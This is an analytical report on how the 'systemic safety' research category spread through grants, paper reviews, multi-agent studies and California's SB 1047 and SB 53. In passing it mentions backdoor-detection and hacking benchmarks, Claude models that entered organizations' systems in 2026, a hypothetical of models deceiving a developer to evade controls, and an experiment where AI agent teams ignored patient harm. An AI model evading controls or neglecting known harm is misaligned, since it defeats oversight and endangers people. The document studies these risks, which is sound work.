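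In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that some forecasts for governments and military commanders were starting to incorporate ML. Phan and colleagues hoped that policymakers would use forecasting systems like theirs, for example to estimate the chance that China would steal OpenAI's model weights. But neither their announcement nor the later evaluations name a government that has relied on such a system in a crisis. Governments would have good reasons to keep such use secret, so this omission is only weak evidence that none has.

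### Where the label went

In 2022, Hendrycks and CAIS used the term "systemic safety" in a workshop, a course and a newsletter. In 2024, CAIS left the term out of a prize competition, and the British government used it for a grant programme.

| Programme | Size | Content of the category | Part about institutions or incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop, 2022 | $100,000 in prizes for all areas | Cyberdefence, better judgement, cooperative AI | One of three example topics |
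| CAIS's ML Safety course, from 2022 | Three lectures on systemic safety | The same three topics | One of three lectures |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000 for eight winners in all areas | Using ML to address risks in how people handle ML systems | None of the eight winners |
| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants, from 2024 | 20 projects, up to £200,000 each | Protecting society and infrastructure from the risks of AI | Seven to ten of the 20 projects |

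Hendrycks set aside no workshop prize money for systemic safety, so papers on it had to compete with work on better-established subjects such as robustness. The ML Safety Newsletter advertised the workshop and gave cyberattacks as its only example of a systemic risk. It later returned to forecasting in *Prophet Arena*, which reports on a benchmark that tests predictions of events before they happen. Most AI forecasters on the benchmark did better than the average trader on Kalshi, a prediction market, but none matched the best humans.

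The course came closer to structural questions. Its lecture on cooperative AI covered the game theory behind problems like the carmakers' choice, and a lecture under another heading covered Leveson's account of accidents. But the section on systemic safety had no programming assignments, unlike those on robustness, monitoring and alignment.

At least one student also had trouble seeing the point. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an engineer from the oil and gas industry liked the course's approach to risk but could not see how better forecasts would make ML safer, how cyberdefence would help align AI with human values, or why AI would solve problems of game theory better than economists do. Woodside, who had helped to write the course, replied on cyberdefence that a developer's care achieves little if thieves steal its models and use them recklessly. That is a good answer, but it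 justifies the work as protection for models and does not address the conditions that make developers careless.

For SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks, Hendrycks and CAIS kept the first three categories from 2021 and renamed the fourth "Safety Applications", but hardly changed its definition. The new name describes the category's content better, since readers wouldn't expect "applications" to cover a race between companies.

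The competition drew nearly 100 submissions, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes the eight winners. All eight test models or AI agents, for example by checking for hidden backdoors or measuring how well they understand biological laboratory procedures. None tests forecasting or the behaviour of an institution. Two winners, Cybench and CVE-Bench, which received $70,000 between them, measure how well AI can hack. Such tests can help identify dangerous models, but neither benchmark measures defence. Government institutes and Anthropic have used Cybench.

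The British programme used the term differently. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) defines systemic safety as safeguarding societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of deploying AI, and contrasts this with making models safer. The aim in 2021 had been to protect AI systems from a dangerous world, so the shared name is weak evidence that the institute took the idea from CAIS. But the reasoning is similar, as the institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* explains that the risks depend on the systems and infrastructure around the models as well as on the models themselves.

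The government set aside £4 million at first and planned to raise this to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. More than 300 groups applied. The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists the winning projects' titles. By a rough count from these titles, four projects are clearly about organizations or their staff, including one on AI in the public sector and one on workplaces. Three more are about how AI agents cooperate or compete. Another three, on hospitals, courts and high-hazard industries, could count as research on institutions or on tools for them. The other ten are mostly about particular technologies and threats, such as wearable devices that invade privacy.

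Between a third and a half of the projects therefore dealt with institutions or incentives, a much larger share than in CAIS's prize. But the institutions were ones that use AI, and judging by the titles, none of the projects studied competition between AI developers or how developers manage their own risks.

In 2025 the AI Safety Institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute. It then announced a Challenge Fund with the same limit of £200,000 per project. The institute still mentioned the danger of systemic disruption in finance, health care and energy, but organized the fund around four security challenges and gave cyberattacks and misuse as examples.

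### Security, profit and incentives

Most of the progress on the original two problems would probably have happened without the category. DARPA justified its contest by citing attacks on the software behind financial systems, public utilities and health care, and its announcement doesn't mention the theft or hijacking of AI models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for using their models in the final.

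Forecasting attracted people who wanted to make money. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, met one founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another who reported beating the stock market by 25%. Founders who lost money had less reason to talk about it, so these stories are weak evidence of skill, though much better evidence of why people build such systems.

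CAIS contributed less than one might expect. Its catalogue in *CAIS AI Safety Research*, which runs to September 2026, has one technical paper under forecasting and none under cyberdefence. The category had some influence, since the forecasting paper, from 2022, gave systemic safety as a reason for its work, and Hendrycks later helped build FiveThirtyNine. Also in 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside gave both problems their top mark for neglect and wrote that "few care about superforecasting". They were right that researchers could make progress, but the neglect ended once there was money to be made and infrastructure to protect.

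Little of this work is structural research, because few of the projects examine why companies or states take risks, but some of the results could still change incentives. A company racing a rival to launch postpones security work because it takes time. If an AI system can find and patch most flaws overnight for a few hundred dollars, the company gains almost nothing by skipping that work.

Patches, however, help only with flaws in code and would not have corrected the misconfigured tests behind the Claude incidents. Carl Macrae's project at the University of Nottingham is the most relevant of the British projects to such failures. It is developing ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them.

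## Did technical safety researchers take up structural questions?

Macrae's project is a single grant, and grants reach only the people who apply for them. Two reviews of published papers cover far more of the field. One categorized safety research from three leading AI companies, and the other categorized a wider academic literature. Both found plenty of work on how single models fail and very little on the incentives around those models, though their search methods would have missed some structural research.

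### What safety papers are about

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included papers that could help developers build AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, provided the paper was on a company's website or its first author worked there. They put each of the resulting 80 papers in the category that fitted best.

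| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Working out what happens inside a model | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Five smaller topics, such as honesty and unlearning | 11 | 14% |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

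The count of zero for interactions is partly due to how the search was done. DeepMind had a game theory team and had helped build Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate. The search left out such papers because the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website didn't link to them, or the title lacked the right words. Including the four papers from the period that Delaney and colleagues mention would have made the share 4 out of 84, or about 5%, slightly more than for honesty.

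They deliberately left out systemic safety, although they call the 2021 problem list "influential" and used it, with six other agendas and surveys, to draw up their categories. They limited their subject to making AI systems themselves safe, which excluded work on the context around those systems. Their figures therefore don't measure how much systemic-safety research the companies did.

Delaney and colleagues gave a structural explanation for why companies might neglect interactions between AI systems. If several companies' trading agents crash a market together, nobody is clearly at fault, whereas a company whose chatbot insults a customer is easy to blame. No company therefore gains much of a reputation by preventing such a crash, and regulators will struggle to write a rule. Delaney and colleagues thought research on these interactions might progress slowly without help from governments,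 philanthropists or universities, though they saw one commercial reason to do it, since customers will want agents that work well together.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked beyond the companies in *AI Safety for Everyone*. In November 2023 they searched two large indexes of academic papers for terms such as "machine learning" together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 well-known works, and kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found. These 383 papers addressed eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system fails on messy or unusual data, followed by a lack of monitoring.

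Their review has one sentence on systemic safety, which they describe as making sure that a system is safe in the broader context of its deployment. The sentence appears under a heading that is mostly about AI systems whose goals differ from people's. One of the two works they cite for it is the paper that introduced Hendrycks's moral benchmark ETHICS, which doesn't cover hackers, crises or competing companies.

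Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh probably screened out some structural work. They kept only papers whose stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI algorithms. A study of how liability law affects the number of safety tests a company runs could fail that requirement, even though it would be entirely about AI safety. The two researchers also left out online forums, where Hendrycks and Woodside had published Pragmatic AI Safety.

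When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped the terms in the papers' titles and abstracts, the largest cluster concerned people, health and society, and included trust and accountability. Yet the largest group of methods consisted of algorithms that researchers tested on data. This suggests that many researchers gave a social reason for their work and then worked on a model, although the map doesn't show whether the same papers did both.

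### How other authors used the four headings

Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, reviewed research up to January 2023 for AI2050, a programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. They name four key approaches to making AI safe and reliable, which match the 2021 headings. Under systemic safety, they discuss running AI in secure environments and building it from trustworthy software. They expect such methods to remain imperfect even in 2050, and add that safety is as much a social problem as a technical one. Under this heading they do not include forecasting or advice for decision-makers, which had made up half of the original category.

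Leech and colleagues do discuss competition elsewhere in their review. They describe geopolitics and governance as hard problems in their own right, and one diagram shows economic and strategic barriers that could stop people from using alignment methods that work. They suggest that this may be a central problem of AI governance. The review therefore covers the carmakers' dilemma, but as a subject for governance researchers rather than for those who make systems reliable.

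Kenton, Krakovna and colleagues (2024) also summarize the four headings in the safety chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They define systemic safety as the safety of the larger context in which people deploy an AI system, with cyber threats as their example. They introduce structural risks separately, as bad outcomes that occur even though the AI does what its designers intended. The chapter concentrates on accidents and leaves structural risks mostly to other chapters. Its discussion of races between developers relies on a 2018 paper by Matthijs Maas, who had applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI three years before the problem list appeared.

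Both groups kept the name "systemic safety" and the part about security. Security was the easiest part to keep because it has an obvious adversary and an established profession to deal with it. It is much harder for a researcher to work out what to do from a phrase like "the larger context".

### A textbook for a wider audience

CAIS gave structural questions much more space in its teaching. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) opens with the four sources of risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the post that launched the textbook, loosely matches each source to a later chapter: rogue AIs to the safety of single systems, organizational risk to safety engineering, AI races to collective action problems, and malicious use to governance.

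A chapter on complex systems warns against studying components in isolation, because interventions often have unintended side effects. For example, widening a road to relieve congestion may attract more drivers and leave traffic just as bad. The chapter on collective action applies game theory to companies, armies and AI systems. It also covers bargaining, evolutionary pressures on AI development, and the difficulty of building AI systems that cooperate.

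The book is for readers without technical training. Its free online course has nine weeks of small-group discussion and four weeks for a project. In *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, a message promoting the book, Smith (2025) reported that the course had taught over 500 students by June 2025. That October, *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (Edson, 2025) invited political scientists to join the next group. Hendrycks has also released an abridged version on Coursera, and one of its three modules covers governance.

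Some participants took up structural questions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists five "best projects" from spring and summer 2025. Judging by their titles, one was about how insiders can help keep AI safe and another was about the centralization of computing power in China. The other three were about attacks on systems of several AI agents, an optimization method, and the trustworthiness of benchmarks. CAIS chose the winners, so the list may reflect CAIS's interests more than its students'.

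The course probably spread structural ideas, but it is weak evidence that technical researchers took them up. People who train models professionally have little reason to take a beginners' course, and 500 students of politics, law or engineering could learn about collective action without affecting technical research.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Some technical researchers made structural arguments of their own. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI improves slowly and no AI system tries to seize power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these institutions need people to do the work.

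If AI does the work more cheaply, that need disappears, and the other forms of influence weaken with it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A strike by half the workforce costs it 40%. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and people's work provides only 10% of revenue, the same strike costs the government 5%, a small enough loss that it can ignore the strikers.

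Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't rely on one institution to correct another. If a government taxed the AI companies and paid everyone an income, they say, citizens would depend on the state at a time when it no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder version of the scenario, people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people can no longer afford basic necessities.

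The 2023 overview described part of this under AI races, where companies automate to keep up and people lose their skills. Kulveit and colleagues also rely on competition, but only in part. A government with no rivals might still replace its officials, because AI would be cheaper and would not refuse orders for reasons of conscience. The argument therefore covers a kind of structural risk that doesn't obviously fit any of the four sources.

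The argument is hard to test because there is no modern economy without human labour to examine. In the US, workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues' nearest comparison is with states that live off resources such as oil and are less responsive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because it was already one before it found the oil.

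*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and of Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario does require AI to improve until it can replace people in most kinds of work, though that could take decades. The scenario also assumes that voters would fail to protect their position while they still had the power to do so, which is more doubtful.

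The proposed remedies include measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't. They also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole civilization of people and AI systems responsive to human values. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

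### Risks between AI systems

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, cover ground that is closer to ordinary ML research. The report has 44 authors, and its publisher is the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that supports research on cooperation involving AI. It describes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail:

- Miscoordination: the systems share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it.
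- Conflict: the systems have different goals and miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none.
- Collusion: the systems cooperate where people want them to compete, for example when pricing algorithms keep the price of petrol high.

On this definition, the two carmakers who both switch off their emergency brakes are in conflict, even though they never fight.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two language models that made driving decisions. They trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following a US rule, and the other to pull over to the left, following an Indian rule. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model did what it was trained to do, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong. The researchers chose rules that clash, so the result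 can't show how often such failures will happen on real roads.

Better communication should make miscoordination rarer as AI improves. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because they stem from the systems' goals, which more capable systems pursue more effectively. This is a good reason to study conflict and collusion separately from the reliability of single models. Hammond and colleagues also point out that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact.

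*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also gives multi-agent risks their own category. One participant called them "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate danger. Clarke and Whittlestone had described structure in general similarly.

### When nobody on the team checks

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) reported experiments on something close to organizational risk. The experiments compared single AI agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model, using the same tasks for both. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient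 to $1,000 or less.

No program could catch 27 of the sepsis cases and stay within budget. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27 costs at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, so a program that stays within it must miss at least half the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between staying within budget and saving more lives.

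In the teams, a project manager divided the work among eight coders who could not contact each other. Srinivasan and colleagues tried five Anthropic models, with about 30 runs for each arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the teams' programs missed about 17 more of the 28 patients than the single agents' programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about five or less for the other two models.

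Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Coders finished their own modules, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data. When agents in a team did notice that the program was missing cases, they were also less likely to try to fix it. The researchers then tried various changes to the team:

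| Change | Result in the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work | Did not close the gap |
| All agents share a group chat | Helped somewhat with two models |
| Every coder is responsible for the safety of the whole program | Did not close the gap |
| The manager first writes a document on safety requirements | Modest and inconsistent help |
| One coder is the safety lead and may change any code | Worked well with three of the five models |
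| Safety lead and safety document together | Worked reliably |

Making everyone responsible failed, which is surprising because high-reliability organizations let anyone raise an alarm. This may be because the coders were allowed to fix problems they came across, but only the safety lead had the job of looking for them. The result fits the 2023 overview's advice to appoint a chief risk officer, provided the officer has real authority, which the one in the overview's story lacks.

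The evidence for the explanation is good but not conclusive. Averaged over the models, single agents did 24 points better than teams. After a statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. But the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, and the AI model that labelled them was given the result of each run beforehand. It was told to rely only on direct quotations, but the information that patients had died may still have led it to search harder for excuses.

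The other tasks gave weaker support. In one set, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview's teams did only 3 points worse than its single agents, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. In a third set of tasks, teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical consulting proposals than a single agent did, and an independent ethics lead corrected this.

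All the agents on a team shared the same goals, so the experiments don't apply to races. They are also an imperfect model of a company, because the agents, unlike employees, could not lose a promotion for raising an alarm. Still, the study put an old question about organizations in a form that ML researchers can test. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, so at least one developer has found a reason to study interactions between AI systems since Delaney and colleagues' review.

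### Influence or parallel development?

These three works mostly cite research from outside CAIS. Kulveit and colleagues write that one of the risks in Critch and Russell's classification "matches ours". They also draw on Dafoe's earlier work on technological competition and on economists who study automation. They cite Hendrycks's paper on natural selection, but not the 2021 problem list or the 2023 overview.

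Hammond and colleagues say that a 2019 paper by David Manheim on failures among several AI systems is the work most similar to theirs, and they place their report close to cooperative AI, the field that Dafoe helped to found. They cite both of Hendrycks's classifications, but they group the problem list with surveys that deal mainly with individual AI systems, and say that the overview mostly limits its discussion of competitive pressure to actors such as companies and states. Srinivasan and colleagues draw on psychologists' studies of bystanders, Vaughan's book about Challenger and the economics of failing organizations. They cite the problem list once, next to *Concrete Problems*, as an example of work on aligning individual systems.

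Two groups of specialists in multi-agent safety remembered the list as about single models, even though one of its four headings covered hazards outside the model. They had some reason to, because most of its problems concerned models and cooperative AI was added later. Citation counts don't show this kind of difference, because a paper that lists the four sources of risk in one sentence adds as much to the 2023 overview's 225 citations as one that builds an experiment on them.

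The categories arguably helped anyway. After 2021, even short summaries of the field often included a heading for hazards outside the model. Readers who saw "systemic safety" beside robustness and alignment at least learned that a safe model might not be enough. Hundreds of people then studied AI races and management in much more depth through the textbook. Citations rarely show this kind of influence, because researchers don't usually cite the course or survey that first interested them in a subject.

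The case against is more specific. Delaney and colleagues used the list but excluded its fourth heading. Leech and colleagues narrowed that heading largely to secure software, and Kenton and colleagues gave it only a brief description and one example. The researchers who did the most structural work drew their arguments from other sources. This evidence suggests that the list more often led people to mention the setting around a model than to study it.

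Even a strong link between reading the list and doing structural work would be hard to interpret, because researchers who already cared about structural questions may have been more likely to read it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers already care about these questions and will work on them, and that 80 of them read the list, along with 180 of the other 900. Even if reading it changes nobody's mind, 31% of readers will do structural work, compared with 3% of non-readers.

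Shared sources cause a similar problem, because works that use the same sources will resemble each other even if neither influenced the other. The 2021 list cites Dafoe's agenda for cooperative AI, which Hammond and colleagues also use, and both the 2023 overview and Srinivasan and colleagues cite Vaughan. Companies also began to deploy teams of AI agents, which gave researchers a reason to study them regardless of what CAIS had written. The clearest sign of parallel development is that David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025, had already called in ARCHES for research on many interacting people and AI systems, a year before the problem list was published.

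## Did CAIS's policy work act on races and organizations, or on models?

CAIS could campaign for new rules as well as rely on researchers to change the conditions around AI models. Its best-known public intervention was a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS released it on 30 May 2023, a few weeks before *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* appeared. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but Meta's leaders did not sign.

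Because the sentence specifies no mechanism, people could sign it whether they feared terrorists, careless engineers, competing companies or a machine that escapes control. CAIS deliberately kept it short. *Statement on AI Risk*, the CAIS page that hosts it, gives the aims as opening up discussion and creating common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Such common knowledge can reassure rivals who race out of fear, but not those who race for gain, like the two carmakers. The three chief executives who signed the statement continued to compete.

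In the press release, Hendrycks said that reducing the risk would "require global action" and pointed to past cooperation on nuclear war. He named a remedy for races between states but not for races between companies. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that, historically, the greatest risks from technology have come from the people who control it. The overview's chapters on races and organizations partly support this view, though that isn't apparent from the statement.

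### What SB 1047 would have required

California's Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, was far more specific. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* lists the CAIS Action Fund, a separate nonprofit for political advocacy, as a co-sponsor alongside Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. (In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it.)

The version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, would have applied to developers of a "covered model". Until 2027, this meant a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices, or a version of such a model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year.

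The cost test affected which models the bill covered. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, so the bill would cover the model. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, the same training would cost about $69 million and the bill would no longer apply. The model would be just as dangerous, but a much poorer company could afford to build it.

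Developers of covered models would have had these duties:

- Before training, they had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol with tests and conditions for a shutdown.
- Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. They could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.
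- Every year from 2026, they had to hire an independent auditor, who would also assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough power.
- They had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.
- They could not stop employees, contractors or unpaid advisers from warning the authorities, and they had to offer staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

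Much of this is about organizations. An auditor who examined the power of senior staff might have noticed that the other executives in the overview's story could outvote the risk officer.

Under one clause of the bill, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could also consider whether its safety protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models. This would have put pressure on a company that fell behind the others. But if all of them had weakened their protocols, each could have said that it was no worse than the rest. The comparison was not conclusive, so a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

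### The governor's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe and might have to act alone, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

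These objections are reasonable if the threshold is meant to measure danger, but weaker if it is meant to identify companies that can afford safety staff and auditors. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* leaned towards the second purpose, saying that the requirements would apply only to "an extremely small set of AI developers". Even so, the bill would not have covered a small company with a dangerous biology model.

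The CAIS newsletter issue *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* instead attributed the veto to industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. CAIS had an interest in that explanation, but the governor could have responded to lobbying and also believed the reasons he gave.

### What survived in SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put these ideas into law. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). A California State Assembly analysis names three sponsors of the bill, none of them CAIS or its Action Fund. CAIS's newsletter called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

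The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the cost test. Most duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

| Proposal in the 2023 overview | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Races** | | |
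| A common safety standard | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | Each large developer writes and follows its own framework |
| Data documentation, human control of key decisions, AI for cyberdefence | None | None |
| International coordination | Only references to international standards | Only references to international standards |
| Public control of general-purpose AI | Plan for a public computing cluster | Plan for a public computing cluster |
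| **Organizations** | | |
| Evidence of safety before training | Protocol before training, tests before release | Summary of risk assessments, at the latest on release |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | Developers describe their use of outside evaluators |
| A chief risk officer | Senior staff responsible for compliance | Framework describes internal governance |
| Response plans | Shutdown ability, incident reports within 72 hours | Framework covers incidents, reports within 15 days |
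| Strong information security | Duty to protect models | Framework describes protection of model weights |
| Staged release, 30% of researchers on safety | None | None |

SB 53 replaced many of the duties on organizations with requirements to describe what they do. Neither bill includes staged release or the 30% target, and neither contains much on races beyond a safety standard. A state can't negotiate treaties, so the absence of international coordination from the bills is weak evidence of what CAIS wanted. The public computing cluster, CalCompute, would give researchers access to computing power, which is very different from public control of the most powerful models.

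Whistleblower protection did become law, although the overview doesn't list it among its suggestions on races and organizations. Older laws already protected any employee who reports a violation of the law, according to CAIS's newsletter. SB 53 adds protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The risk officer in the overview's story could therefore have warned the attorney general, but SB 53 might not have freed the officer to warn the public.

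The law is less useful for learning from near misses. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. SB 1047 would have covered any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Claude models that entered real organizations' systems in 2026 injured nobody, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report those cases under SB 53 unless the models had deceived the company to get around its controls.

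### "Systemic risk" in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses "systemic" in nearly the opposite sense to the 2021 problem list. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and has serious effects on the EU's market, public health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The model's provider must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

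The EU's AI Act uses "systemic" to describe how far harm can spread. Hendrycks and colleagues in 2021, and more explicitly Hendrycks and Mazeika in 2022, used it to describe a hazard in the setting around the model. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon may be a systemic risk under the Act, but its dangerous knowledge is an inherent hazard under the 2022 definitions. A hospital that mutes the monitor on its drug pumps has a systemic hazard in the 2022 sense, but not a systemic risk under the Act. So a rise in official documents about "systemic risk" is not evidence that CAIS's concept has spread.

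### Can rules for each developer slow a race?

One reading is that a threshold on models is only a practical way to identify which companies to regulate. SB 53 fits this reading because its revenue threshold applies to companies, and its governance and whistleblowing provisions concern management. The 2023 overview also explains how regulation could affect the race itself. Companies will be more willing to develop safety measures if they can't sell products without them, especially if their competitors face the same standard. The California state senator who wrote SB 53 similarly said in a press release that it would turn voluntary commitments into a "level playing field".

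A more sceptical reading is that rules for individual developers do not change the competition between them. Neither bill limits how fast companies may build more capable models or gives them any assurance that rivals abroad will hold back.

The choice between these readings depends on whether a rule sets a real standard and whether the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. In the carmakers' game, each firm gains one point by switching off its brake, so an expected penalty of more than one point removes the temptation for both, even though the law deals with each firm separately. A rule for individual companies can therefore change a race if it meets both conditions.

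Suppose a company has spent $500 million on computing power to train a model and can earn an extra $20 million by launching early, without the tests it promised. Under SB 53, the penalty for failing to follow its own framework is at most $1 million per violation, so after one violation the company would still be at least $19 million ahead. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have been up to 10% of the computing cost, or $50 million, but only if the violation had caused harm or theft or created an imminent risk to public safety. The expected penalty would have exceeded the $20 million gain if the company thought it had more than a 40% chance of paying the full amount. SB 1047 would also have let courts award damages or stop the release.

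Late amendments to SB 53 lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, but even $10 million would not have been enough in this example. Bad publicity might cost the company more than the fine. But a company can avoid a violation by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Some developers' policies already let them loosen their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protections, and SB 53 would make that change public but not prevent it.

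Both bills therefore acted on organizations, SB 1047 much more strongly. SB 1047 might also have weakened the incentive to race among developers subject to California law, while SB 53 probably does so only slightly. Even in draft, SB 53 demanded much less of developers than SB 1047. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to have that ability. The final law doesn't require even this disclosure.

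Companies can also check on one another without a law. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Such tests could have reassured each company about the other's safeguards, but SB 53 doesn't require the companies to try again.

### Chips and American leadership

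After SB 1047, the Action Fund's agenda moved further from the management of AI companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* has four headings:

- American leadership in making AI chips, with more federal money, skilled immigration and faster permits.
- Security of computing power, with stricter enforcement of export controls, a registry of advanced chips, and hardware that disables a chip in an unauthorized country.
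- Prevention of malicious use, with safeguards, whistleblower protection and rules that make providers of advanced models identify their customers.
- Global cooperation, with international standards, a network of AI safety institutes and joint work on chip supply chains.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund still listed these headings on its website in July 2026. None concerns competition between American developers. The only clear measure on organizations is whistleblower protection, which is listed as a defence against security threats. No bill comparable to SB 1047 appears on the page.

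The Action Fund has also adopted the language of the AI race. Its *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* said that the United States had a narrow window to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology". Two years earlier, CAIS's researchers had called failure to stop the AI race the most likely reason for an existential catastrophe. The Action Fund later joined a coalition that aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030, as its *Joining the ASAP Coalition* announced.

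There is a structural case for this agenda. A country with a secure lead can take precautions without being overtaken, but a close rival would tempt it to drop them. Controls on chips could also make an international agreement easier to verify, because inspectors could count chips if a registry recorded who owned them. The Action Fund lists verification among the aims of its supply-chain work.

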